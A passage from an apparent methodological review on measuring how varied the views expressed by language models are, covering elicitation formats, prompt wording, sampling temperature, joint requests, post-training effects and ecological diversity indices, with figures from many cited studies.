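A sample's coverage applies only to the prompt that produced it. A sample may cover 99% of a model's answers to one question about car-free streets and still miss views that a differently worded question would bring out. The answer format also affects the result.

### Three ways to read an opinion

The quickest method is to give the model a question with lettered options and look up the probability of each letter as the next token. This takes a single run, but it only works if the developer makes the probabilities available. Another method is to sample many answers and count them. If each answer is one letter and the sampling settings don't change the probabilities, each letter's share of the answers approaches its probability. The shares can differ from those probabilities if the model reasons or writes an essay before it chooses.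 A third method is to ask the model for percentages, such as the share of a group that would pick each option.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared letter probabilities and stated percentages with a variant of repeated sampling, in which the model writes 30 answers in a row in one output. In the first test, the prompt gave a biased coin's probability of heads and asked for a simulated flip, so the model had all the information it needed. The letter probabilities were still far from the correct values, while the stated percentages and the 30-flip sequences were much closer.

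They then asked models to answer survey questions as a named group, such as Democrats, would, and measured the distance from the group's real answers. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each answer, so 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

| Model | Letter probabilities | 30 answers in one output | Stated percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
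| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |

The letter probabilities did worse than an uninformed guess that gives every option an equal share, which would have scored 0.363. This is partly because the probabilities were concentrated on one or two options. Flattening them mathematically improved GPT-4's score to 0.273 but Llama's only to 0.469.

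The choice of method can greatly change a diversity index. Suppose a model's letter probabilities for the three positions on car-free streets are 97%, 2% and 1%, but it states percentages of 50, 30 and 20. The distance between the two distributions is 0.47, similar to the distances in the first column. At order 1, the effective number of views is 1.17 using the letter probabilities and 2.80 using the stated percentages.

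Some later work has favoured stated percentages. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) adopted them because of Meister and colleagues' results. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the Ability of LLMs to Recapitulate Americans' Distributional Responses*, found that asking directly for a distribution predicted poll results more accurately than asking for individual answers, and cost much less.

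Stated percentages seem like the wrong tool for measuring the values a model expresses, because they estimate what other people think. A model could correctly estimate support for keeping current access at 20% and never argue for that position. Meister and colleagues call this difference a "knowledge-to-simulation gap". Sampled answers are closer to what users read, if the prompts resemble the ones users write.

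### Forced choice and free text

Users rarely ask a chatbot to choose from a fixed set of answers. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this format matters, using the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to force a choice.

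Without such a prompt, the models often didn't choose. Three of the four GPT models never did, and even the most compliant of the ten models, a version of Mistral 7B, picked an option only 75.8% of the time. Of 100 answers without a choice that the researchers read, 63% gave arguments for both sides and only 6% were refusals. Forcing a choice therefore removes mostly two-sided answers, which researchers studying Overton pluralism want to find.

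When the prompt added that the user would lose their job if the model did not comply, one version of GPT-3.5 complied more often, but the Llama 2 models mostly stopped complying.

Röttger and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for free text, such as a blog post that took a clear stance on the statement. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same with 23. Neither model shifted the other way on any statement. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so multiple choice probably favours agreement, free text favours disagreement, or both.

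Those were small or old models, and the test used only ten free-text prompts. Several of the same researchers have since built a far larger test, *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026). It combines 3,916 requests for writing help, taken from real conversations, with 212 political issues, each framed neutrally, positively and negatively. The researchers ran 1,000 of the requests on ten models and had a language model sort the responses into refusals and five stances, from only positive to only negative.

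With neutral framing, each model took one stance in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues. GPT-4o-mini did so on 180 of the 212 issues. When one stance makes up at least half of the texts, the Hill number of order infinity is at most 2, so the answers on those issues were fairly concentrated even across a thousand different requests.

Writing tasks also produce few refusals. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, the Swedish election study, used the same method and found refusal rates ranging from 0.1% for Mistral's model to 2.9% for DeepSeek's.

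The disadvantage of free text is that each answer has to be classified by the view it expresses. In a check of 900 texts from IssueBench, the classifier almost never confused positive with negative, but it labelled 34 of the 157 neutral texts as leaning to one side. Errors like these make a model that is always neutral appear to express several views. *Too Open for Opinion?* (2026), a position paper on simulating people with language models, argues for free text anyway, partly because it can reveal views that nobody thought to list.

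### Option letters and answer scales

Multiple-choice answers can depend more on the labels than on the content. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) shuffled the order of the options and the letters attached to them, and collected 3,000 response distributions. For most survey questions, the models significantly favoured certain letters and positions. The position preference was considerably weaker in larger models, but the letter preference was common at every size they tested.

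Shuffling the answer options, the usual remedy, stops any one view from benefiting from its letter, but it makes the letter bias look like variety in a diversity index. Suppose a model always picks "A", whatever it stands for. If the three positions on car-free streets keep the same letters throughout, the effective number of views is 1. If the researcher shuffles them so that each position is "A" equally often, the effective number is 3, the highest possible. Neither number measures the model's views. To detect this bias, a researcher can change the order and check whether the answer follows the letter or the content.

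The number of points on the scale also changes the result. Suppose a model is neutral in 60% of its answers, agrees in 20% and disagrees in 20%. At order 2, the effective number is 2.27. If the researcher removes the neutral option and those answers split evenly between agreement and disagreement, the effective number falls to 2. If they all become agreement, it falls to 1.47. The researcher can't tell from the original answers which will happen.

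*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) questions whether survey tests of "cultural alignment", the match between a model's answers and those of a culture, measure a property of the model. One assumption it tests is that the results are not an artefact of the evaluation's design. It concludes that current survey-based methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks.

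Rating scales are also sensitive to wording when a model does the scoring. When Kim and colleagues reworded the instructions for scoring values in texts, the scores changed by an average of 3.6 points on a scale from −10 to 10, which is enough to turn mild support into mild opposition. With their ranking method, the average change was 2.3 points. If a study collects free text and scores it automatically, its results therefore depend on the wording of both the prompt that produces the answers and the prompt that scores them.

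### Rewording the question

In their 2024 study, Röttger and colleagues also asked the multiple-choice questions in ten nearly identical ways. They used settings that make a model answer the same prompt the same way every time, so any change came from the wording. GPT-3.5 agreed that "sex outside marriage is usually immoral" when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". Its answers switched between agreement and disagreement on 23 of the 62 statements, and Mistral's did so on 14. When the models answered in free text, the counts fell to 13 and 10.

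Each model's overall position on the compass moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, but both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter under every wording. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the test on similar grounds, citing evidence that models' political leanings point in the same direction across questionnaires. This reasonably supports the claim that a model leans left, but it is less useful for measuring diversity, because a diversity index depends on the size of the shares, which can change a lot while the lean stays the same.

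Larger models seem less sensitive to wording. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) found that larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models changed sides less often than smaller ones when the wording changed. However, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model took a clear side nearly every time, while the 12-billion-parameter one did so in only slightly more than half of cases. Some of the larger model's stability may therefore reflect that it took a side less often.

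Other changes in wording, even seemingly small ones, give the model a different task. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026) compared five phrasings on eight models. Asking a model to "map out the range of existing opinions" suppressed its own stance as effectively as asking for the expert consensus. A confident claim by the user drew out a stance almost as strongly as an explicit invitation to give one, and more strongly for some models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for the range of opinions suits a test of Overton pluralism, but if a researcher used that prompt to estimate how often a model takes each side, most answers would not take one.

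### The language of the prompt and of the reasoning

*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with several prompting methods. To reduce the effect of wording, the researchers took the majority stance across several paraphrases. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, the stance never changed.

Translating the prompt had the strongest effect of any method, changing the stance in 30 cases, although only seven of the models had results for translated prompts. The researchers suggest that a prompt in a given language makes the model rely more on texts in that language. Turkish texts, for instance, may more often support Turkey in its dispute with Greece over Aegean islands. If they are right, translation should matter most for issues that divide speakers of different languages, and less for issues such as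 car-free streets.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and the language of that reasoning also affects how varied the answers are. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) kept the question and final answer in English and changed only the language of the reasoning, by starting it with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". They sampled 15 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions and grouped functionally equivalent answers together.

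When Qwen3-8B reasoned in English, it gave an average of 4.3 different answers out of 15. The average across 14 other languages was 5.4, with Hebrew at 6.2 and Chinese hardly different from English. All four models tested had a higher average in the non-English languages, and their answers tended to vary more in languages whose internal representations were further from those of English. Mixing languages increased the variety further and, in a separate test, also broadened the range of cultural values in the answers.

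The size of the gain depends on the measure. For Qwen3-8B, the count of different answers rose by about a quarter, but the average similarity between answers fell only from 0.87 to 0.85, so a researcher using that measure might have seen almost no effect. Some of the extra variety may also consist of worse answers. For a version of DeepSeek, one of the four models, switching from English to Hebrew raised the count from 5.7 to 7.4 but lowered the quality score from 95.8 to 89.2 out of 100.

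### Evidence that expressed values are stable

Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. They then compared each model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on a topic, between multiple choice and free text, and between English, Chinese, German and Japanese. Large models were relatively consistent on all four comparisons, and at least as consistent as the study's 165 human participants on paraphrases and related questions.

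Consistency varied by topic. Tuned models, like people, were much less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

Much of the conflict between Moore and colleagues' conclusion and the 2024 results on the Political Compass Test probably comes from the choice of models. The 2024 paraphrase test used GPT-3.5 and a model with 7 billion parameters, while Moore and colleagues' conclusion applies to models with at least 34 billion. They suggest this explanation, and the results for Gemma and Qwen support it.

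Another difference is that Röttger and colleagues counted changes in the chosen answer, while Moore and colleagues measured changes in the probability of each option. If the probability of "yes" drops from 60% to 40%, the most likely answer changes, but Moore and colleagues' measure counts this as a small fraction of a complete reversal from 100% to 0%. Their human participants had to pick one answer, so any change counted as a complete reversal. The comparison therefore probably makes the models look more consistent, relative to people, than they are.

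A model's answers can vary erratically from one wording to the next and still have a very stable average over hundreds of wordings. For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues checked how many of the 1,000 requests they needed. A random 250 gave almost the same distribution of stances as the full set, and the difference was smaller than the typical difference between two models from the same family.

A model can be consistent and still express a range of views. One that splits its answers evenly between two views under every paraphrase is perfectly consistent, and its effective number of views is 2. Moore and colleagues found that base models were generally more consistent than tuned ones, which is compatible with the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers.

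### Detectability

Ecologists face the same difficulty with their equipment. A pitfall trap, a cup sunk into the ground, catches beetles that walk into it, while a light trap catches moths that fly at night. Each samples poorly the animals that the other catches, and even a single trap catches some species more easily than others. An animal's detectability is the probability that a survey records it when it is present.

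Suppose two species are equally common, but a trap catches 80% of one and 20% of the other. The two species then make up 80% and 20% of the catch, so the effective number of species at order 2 is 1.47 instead of 2. An ecologist who knows both catch rates can correct the error by dividing each count by its rate.

Field researchers can estimate how easily a survey misses a species by visiting the same site repeatedly. If the species is recorded on only some visits within a short period, it was probably there throughout and missed on the others. A species with a 30% chance of detection on each visit has a 17% chance of being missed on five visits in a row.

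The analogy with prompts breaks down at one point. A wood contains a certain number of beetles whether or not anyone sets a trap, but a model has no shares of views until someone prompts it. There is no true figure to recover by correcting for the prompt. What a researcher can do instead is state a population of prompts, meaning a description of which prompts the result should apply to and how common each one is. If prompt $k$ makes up a fraction $w_k$ of that population, and view $i$ has a share of $p_{ik}$ in the answers to it, the overall share of the view is

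$$p_i = \sum_k w_k\,p_{ik}$$

The weight given to each wording of a question can affect measured diversity as much as the answers do. Suppose a model favours expanding car-free streets in 90% of its answers to a general question, but in only 20% when the question mentions people who rely on cars. If users ask the two questions equally often, 55% of answers favour expansion and the effective number at order 1 is 1.99. If nine in ten users ask the general question, 83% of answers favour expansion and the effective number is 1.58.

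*Narrowing the Horizon*, the study of climate solutions, comes closest to an ecologist's model of detectability. For each topic, it models the chance that an answer mentions the topic as

$$\text{logit}(p) = \alpha + \beta + \gamma_{\text{family}} + \delta_{\text{prompt}}$$

Here $\text{logit}(p)$ is the logarithm of the odds, $\alpha$ is a baseline, $\beta$ is the effect of post-training, and the last two terms are the effects of the model family and of the prompt's wording. Each of the 64 wordings has its own tendency to bring out a topic. The study treats these tendencies as random draws from a wider population of similar wordings, so its conclusions about post-training do not depend on those 64 alone. But because the terms are added together, the formula assumes that a wording which favours nuclear energy does so equally in every model, much like assuming that a trap works equally well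 in every wood. The researchers chose the words that were combined to make the wordings, and they do not claim that users write them in those proportions.

IssueBench comes closest to having a stated population of prompts. The researchers started with 1.77 million opening messages from five collections of real conversations and narrowed them down to about 8,700 requests for writing help on political issues. Annotators then replaced the issue in each request with a blank, removed details tied to the issue and phrases that favoured a side, and kept everything else, including spelling mistakes. Meister and colleagues had stayed with multiple choice partly because, they said, nobody had established how users naturally ask for long answers about opinions, and IssueBench fills that gap.

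IssueBench still differs from real use in ways that affect diversity. Each distinct request counts once, however many people wrote it, so "write a very bad and chaotic rap" has the same weight as a plain request for an essay. Every request is paired with every issue, including combinations that users may never have tried. The largest difference is probably the removal of slanted phrases. When a slant was put back in, GPT-4o-mini wrote consistently positive texts on 167 of the 212 issues when they were framed positively, and consistently negative texts on 197 when they were framed negatively. If many users ask for one side, but not all for the same side, the texts a model produces in practice are more varied than its answers to neutral requests. IssueBench also covers only English and only writing tasks. Nobody seems to have built an equivalent for direct requests for a model's advice or opinion.

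Stating the population of prompts also simplifies the sampling theory. If a researcher draws prompts at random according to their weights and samples one answer to each, the answers are independent draws from the overall distribution, and the formulas for sample coverage apply to the whole population of prompts. Fifty answers to each of 64 prompts are not independent draws from that distribution, because answers to the same prompt resemble each other, as insects from the same trap do.

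The 250 requests used for IssueBench were enough to estimate the shares of five broad stances and refusals well, but may be too few for finer categories. A view that appears in 1% of answers across the population would have an 8% chance of being missing from the sample.

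## Sampling temperature and other ways of drawing several answers

After settling on the prompts, a researcher still has to choose how to draw the answers. The best-known setting is temperature, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities over the next token, the fragment of text it writes next. If the model gives token $i$ a probability of $p_i$, then at temperature $T$ the chance of drawing that token is

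$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay as the model computed them. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the likelier tokens, and as $T$ approaches 0 the model always picks the most likely one. Higher temperatures bring the probabilities closer together.

### One-letter answers

Suppose a model answers the question about car-free streets with a single letter, and its probabilities for the three positions are 90%, 7% and 3%. At $T = 2$ the exponent is ½, so the formula takes the square root of each probability (0.949, 0.265 and 0.173) and divides each root by the sum of all three, 1.386.

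| Temperature | Expand broadly | Expand with exemptions | Keep current access | Effective number, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 90% | 7% | 3% | 1.47 |
| 2 | 68.4% | 19.1% | 12.5% | 2.31 |

The order of the views is the same at every temperature, but the effective number more than doubles between the first row and the last. The reported diversity of a multiple-choice answer therefore depends partly on the temperature setting. Richness is 3 in every row, but finding all three views takes more answers at low temperatures. For a 95% chance of seeing "keep current access" at least once, a researcher needs about 100 answers at $T = 1$ and about 2,700 at $T = 0.5$.

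Temperature can also change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose models A and B had answered with single letters, and the shares given earlier were their probabilities at $T = 1$. Model B's two shares are equal, so they stay equal at any temperature and its effective number stays at 2. Lowering the temperature only to 0.9 reduces model A's effective number at order 1 from 2.18 to 1.91, which puts it below model B.

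Many studies also use a setting called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ and discards the rest. In the example, a top-p of 0.95 removes "keep current access" even at $T = 1$, because the other two positions add up to 97%. Programs usually apply the temperature first. At $T = 0.6$ the leading position rises to 98%, so a top-p of 0.95 leaves only that position and the effective number is exactly 1. Karouzos and colleagues used this combination of temperature and top-p for Olmo 3, although their models wrote free text, where the effect on views is less direct.

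### Ordered scales

If the three options form a scale from 1 to 3, temperature changes the average answer as well as the spread. In the example, the mean is 1.01 at $T = 0.5$, 1.13 at $T = 1$ and 1.44 at $T = 2$, and it approaches the scale's midpoint, 2, as the temperature rises further. A researcher who raises the temperature to get more variety therefore also makes the model look more moderate.

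Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, proposed a correction. They multiply each flattened probability by a second factor,

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\, e^{\beta r_k}$$

where $r_k$ is the number of the option on the scale, and they choose $\beta$ so that the mean stays where it was at $T = 1$. In the example, the corrected effective number at $T = 2$ is 1.49 instead of 2.31. No set of shares on a three-point scale with a mean of 1.13 scores higher than that. Nearly all of the apparent gain in variety came from moving the model's average opinion towards the middle.

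The method was applied to recent models, including versions of GPT 5.4 and Gemma 4, which answered World Values Survey questions as people from ten countries. The models' answers varied much less than people's did. Lowering the temperature below 1 made the predicted country averages less accurate with every style of prompt. The correction brought the spread of the answers much closer to the human spread without changing the averages, even though the temperature for each question was chosen using only the other questions.

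### Temperatures fitted to human answers

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) tested how far temperature can close the gap between a model's answers and a population's. The test used a very small model, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, and about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is how far answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

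The average distance was 0.22 with no adjustment. It fell to 0.17 with the single temperature that worked best overall, and to 0.11 with a separate temperature for each question. The 0.11 figure is a best case, because choosing those temperatures required the human answers to every question. Retraining the model on some of the questions gave 0.13 on questions left out of the retraining.

Changing the temperature doesn't change which options the model rates as more probable. If most people choose "agree" and the model gives "disagree" a higher probability, a high temperature can at best make the two nearly equal. Some of the improvement in Jo's study may therefore come from replacing a confident wrong answer with a nearly uniform guess, which would reduce the distance without making the model's answers reflect what people think.

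Two other studies from 2026 changed the temperature while models answered surveys in the role of particular people. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) asked Phi-3, a small model from 2024, to answer as a member of groups such as Germans or conservatives. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 reduced the average distance from the group's real answers from 0.235 to 0.213, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. For versions of the model that other researchers had trained on online posts by members of each group, the distance fell from 0.223 to 0.192. The variance of the answers rose in both cases, and fewer questions got the same answer every time. But the number of invalid answers rose markedly.

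Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Expressing Social Emotions*, found much less benefit. They asked six models from 2024 and 2025 how strongly they would express emotions such as pride or guilt in everyday situations, on a scale of 1 to 6, and drew 190 answers to each prompt. The effective number of scale points at order 1 averaged 2.8 when models answered as white Americans, against 4.9 for real participants. When models answered as Mexicans and Chileans, it averaged 3.3 and 3.2, against 5.3 for people from both countries.

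They then raised each model's temperature as far as they could while its answers stayed usable. For most models the effective number hardly changed. The exception was Qwen 3, whose effective number rose by 3.4 for the American role, where it had previously used fewer than two scale points. But greater spread helps only if the extra answers go to the options that people choose, and Qwen's answers matched the human patterns less well at the higher temperature. Its score for reproducing nine findings from the original psychology study fell from 4 to 1, on a scale from −9 to 9.

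The highest usable temperature was often not very high. At $T = 1.5$, over 70% of the open models' answers were in the wrong format, which would leave fewer than 57 valid answers out of 190. Dropping the invalid answers can distort the shares, just as dropping refusals can. One of the six models, a reasoning model from OpenAI, could run only at its default temperature.

### Why free text behaves differently

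Temperature acts on tokens. Each token in a multiple-choice answer stands for one view, but in free text thousands of token sequences can express the same view, so a higher temperature may change only the wording. For example, "The city should close more streets" and "More streets ought to be closed" use different tokens but count as one view.

Temperature can even reduce the variety of views. Suppose a model's first word decides which side its answer takes. One word, with a probability of 50%, leads to an answer in favour of keeping current access. Ten other words, with a probability of 5% each, lead to answers in favour of expansion.

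| Temperature | Keep current access | Expand | Effective openings, $q = 1$ | Effective views, $q = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 9% | 1.67 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 6.32 | 2 |
| 2 | 24% | 76% | 9.98 | 1.74 |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 increases the variety of openings but lowers the variety of views, because probability shifts from a view with one standard phrasing to a view that the model can phrase in many ways. The most likely view also changes, which can't happen with one-letter answers. The effect is harder to predict for real answers, which are longer, but the example shows that raising the temperature doesn't always increase the variety of views.

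Experiments with real models suggest that much of the randomness affects the wording. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues ran Mistral 7B at temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0, its ratings stayed largely the same, while the text around them became longer and followed the requested format less closely.

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, found a similar pattern in fiction. They showed a judging model a reference story and two others, and recorded how often it picked a story by the same author as the reference as the closer match in plot. For the version of Olmo 3 with only the first stage of post-training, this rate fell from 99.2% to 76.9% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 1.0. It hardly changed for versions from later stages. Top-p had no consistent effect on any version. The judge agreed with human annotators 77% of the time, so small differences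 mean little, but the 22-point drop is probably real.

### The Community Alignment study

Zhang and colleagues directly measured the effect of temperature on values in the research that produced the Community Alignment dataset. They used the two axes of the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, one of which runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy.

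The study first surveyed 15,000 people, recruited by the polling company YouGov in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four replies. Three replies were prepared to represent the two ends of a value dimension and a balance between them, and the fourth was an ordinary reply from a Llama model. In every country the average preference was close to balanced, but substantial numbers of people fell into each quarter of the map.

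The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had another model judge where each reply fell relative to the balanced one. At $T = 1$, nearly every model's average score for English replies was in the secular, self-expressive quarter. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both secular and self-expressive values. The tilt was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

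Runs at temperatures of 0 and 0.5 showed no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values, as one would expect from the example with eleven openings.

When Zhang and colleagues drew four replies separately from each model at $T = 1$, an average of 15% of the four-reply sets included a traditional reply, as noted earlier, and 30% included a survival reply. They then asked each model for all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." The averages rose to 60% for traditional replies and 53% for survival replies, although the prompt did not name any particular values.

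Suppose every separate reply had the same chance of leaning traditional. If 15% of sets of four include at least one such reply, the chance per reply is about 4%, and a researcher would need sets of about 23 separate replies to raise that share from 15% to 60%. The true number is probably higher, because some prompts and models almost never produce a traditional reply, and extra samples from them add little.

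The judge's errors make the exact rates uncertain. On replies with known labels, it was right 80% to 91% of the time, depending on language and value dimension. But the same judge scored both methods, so its errors are unlikely to explain a fourfold increase.

The researchers call the method negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They also used sets of candidate replies to train Llama models to favour each of the four values. Training had almost no effect when the replies were drawn separately from one model or came from 21 models. When the replies came from joint requests to a single model, the retrained versions beat the originals in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. The final dataset uses joint requests for most of its opening replies and contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people.

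### What a joint request measures

Joint requests are useful for finding out which views a model can express, but they are a poor measure of how often it expresses them. Suppose a model argues for expanding car-free streets in 99 of 100 separate answers, but lists all three positions whenever someone asks for three. The joint request gives an effective number of 3, while users who ask the ordinary question nearly always read the same view. The answers in a joint reply also depend on each other, so estimates of sample coverage should treat the whole reply as one observation, as ecologists do with the catch from a single trap.

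Verbalized sampling, proposed in a 2025 paper of that name, is meant to recover the shares as well. The model lists several answers in one reply and gives a probability for each, and the researcher draws from the list according to those probabilities. This combines a joint request with the stated percentages that Meister and colleagues tested, and it has the same weakness. The method is useful for producing varied answers, but a diversity index based on the stated probabilities describes the list, not the model's ordinary behaviour. Drawing a hundred separate answers and comparing their shares with the stated probabilities would show how much the two differ.

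A researcher can also ask for one answer at a time and tell the model to make each different from the last. Thennal D K and Hatzel tried a strict version in which several models took turns and each saw every earlier story. The models repeated themselves less, but their stories were still much more like each other than like stories by people. Brainstorming had a similarly limited effect in the King's College London study of climate solutions.

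These results look less favourable than those of Zhang and colleagues, partly because the tests differ in difficulty. A set of four replies passes Zhang and colleagues' test if a single reply leans the right way, which is much easier than matching the variety of human stories. Zhang and colleagues also told the models to vary the values in their replies, whereas a model told to be different can change the setting or the names instead.

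### Where post-training narrows the answers

If temperature adds so little diversity to the answers of a model's later versions, it matters which stage of training made those answers so similar. Post-training usually has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns which answer in a pair is better. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers and receives rewards for good ones.

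Karouzos and colleagues measured the variety of meaning in Olmo 3's answers after each stage, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
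| Reinforcement learning only | | | | 93% |

The reasoning version lost almost all its variety in the first stage, when it imitated answers from only two other models. The direct version started from that narrowed model and regained a median of 40% of the lost variety by training on examples from more sources, but preference tuning then removed much of the gain. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the training data affects when variety is lost, though both versions end up with about the same amount.

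On PRISM, the dataset with contested topics, the base model's answers had a Vendi score of 4.6 out of a possible 16, and both fully trained versions scored 1.6. The versions that skipped the first two training stages and had only reinforcement learning stayed between 4.2 and 4.6, but their answers were barely better than the base model's. A judging model picked their answers over the base model's in 52% to 63% of comparisons, against more than 90% for the two fully trained versions.

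The wording of the answers did not narrow in the same way. For stories, the score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the reasoning version, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only different phrases would have concluded that post-training made the stories much more varied.

All versions ran at $T = 0.6$, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. The base model would probably have shown even more variety at 1.0, so the study may understate the total loss of variety.

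Karouzos and colleagues argue that changes at the time of use cannot fix the problem alone. Their main evidence is that preventing the reasoning version from reasoning did not restore any variety. This is good evidence that the reasoning step is not the cause, but they did not test joint requests. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that post-trained models can still produce replies with traditional and survival values when a prompt asks for a range, so post-training may change a model's default replies more than the range it can produce. However, the two studies used different models and measures, and Karouzos and colleagues note that their measures cannot identify which perspectives disappeared.

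### Which temperature is the model's own

Williams and colleagues write that no clear, natural value of temperature guarantees the best results. This is true if the best result is the closest match to human answers, because the right setting then depends on the question and the population. A temperature fitted to one country's survey reflects how the model compares with that country and is not a property of the model itself.

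If the aim is to describe the model, $T = 1$ without top-p is the most defensible setting, because it is the only one that leaves the computed probabilities unchanged. Training also fits a base model's probabilities to the text it learns from, so at $T = 1$ it should produce different continuations about as often as they occur in such text. This second argument is weaker after post-training, which rewards good answers and does not tie the probability of a view to how common the view is among people.

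Users, however, read answers drawn at the settings the developer chose. A study of what the public sees should use the product's defaults, even if these are far from $T = 1$. Some models can only be sampled at their default settings.

With one-letter answers, readers can use the published probabilities at $T = 1$ to calculate the index at any other temperature. Free-text answers can't be converted this way, so each temperature requires a new set. It is usually practical to collect one set of answers at $T = 1$ and another at the default temperature. If two models swap places between these settings, each ranking needs to be reported with its temperature.

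## Separating variety within one prompt, persona or model from variety between them

Suppose a researcher asks two more models a question about car-free streets, worded in 100 different ways, and draws many answers to each wording. Model C's answers split evenly between expanding the streets and keeping current access, whatever the wording. Model D always gives the same answer to the same wording, but it favors expansion for half of the wordings and current access for the other half. When each model's answers are pooled across wordings, each view has a 50% share, so both models have an effective number of 2 at every order.

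Model C has breadth, because anyone who asks it the question a few times will probably see both views. Someone who asks model D will see only one, and model D is unstable because which view they see depends on an irrelevant choice of words.

Ecologists separate diversity within units from diversity between them, using terms that Robert Whittaker introduced in 1960. Alpha diversity is the average diversity within a unit, such as one site or one paraphrase of a prompt. Gamma diversity is the diversity of all the units pooled, and beta diversity is the variation between them. Leinster cites a later survey that concluded Whittaker had no exact definition of beta in mind. The simplest of Whittaker's versions of beta is gamma divided by alpha.

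| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Beta is also an effective number, but of units rather than views. It is 1 when all the paraphrases give the same distribution of answers, and 2 when they differ as much as two equally large groups with no views in common.

A researcher who draws only one answer to each paraphrase can't make this distinction, because a single answer has no variety. Alpha is then 1 for both models, and model C looks as unstable as model D. Two answers to each paraphrase are enough at order 2 if there are many paraphrases. Model C's two answers disagree for about half of the paraphrases, which gives an alpha of $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. Model D's two answers never disagree, so its alpha is 1.

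Whether a high beta is good or bad depends on the unit.

| Unit | High alpha | High beta |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | Each answer covers several views, as in Overton pluralism | Different answers to one prompt express different views |
| Paraphrase | The model varies its view under any wording | The wording decides the view |
| Persona | Each simulated person wavers | Simulated people disagree, as steerable pluralism requires |
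| Model | Each model expresses many views | The choice of model decides the view |

### Subtracting or dividing

Ecologists have disagreed for decades about whether to define beta as gamma minus alpha or gamma divided by alpha. Subtraction works badly with the Gini–Simpson index. Suppose two prompts each bring out 20 equally common views, with no overlap. The index is 0.95 for each prompt and 0.975 for the pool, so the difference is only 0.025. If each prompt instead brings out a single, different view, the index is 0 for each prompt and 0.5 for the pool. The prompts share no views in either case, yet the difference is 20 times as large in the second.

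With effective numbers, gamma is $20 \times 2 = 40$ in the first case and $1 \times 2 = 2$ in the second. Beta is 2 in both cases, as it should be.

Subtracting alpha from gamma to get beta fails because the index can't exceed 1. When alpha is 0.95, beta can't exceed 0.05, however different the prompts are. *Partitioning diversity into independent alpha and beta components* (Jost, 2007) gives conditions that prevent this, including that alpha must be mathematically unrelated to beta, and that a given number must stand for the same amount of diversity whether it describes alpha, beta or gamma.

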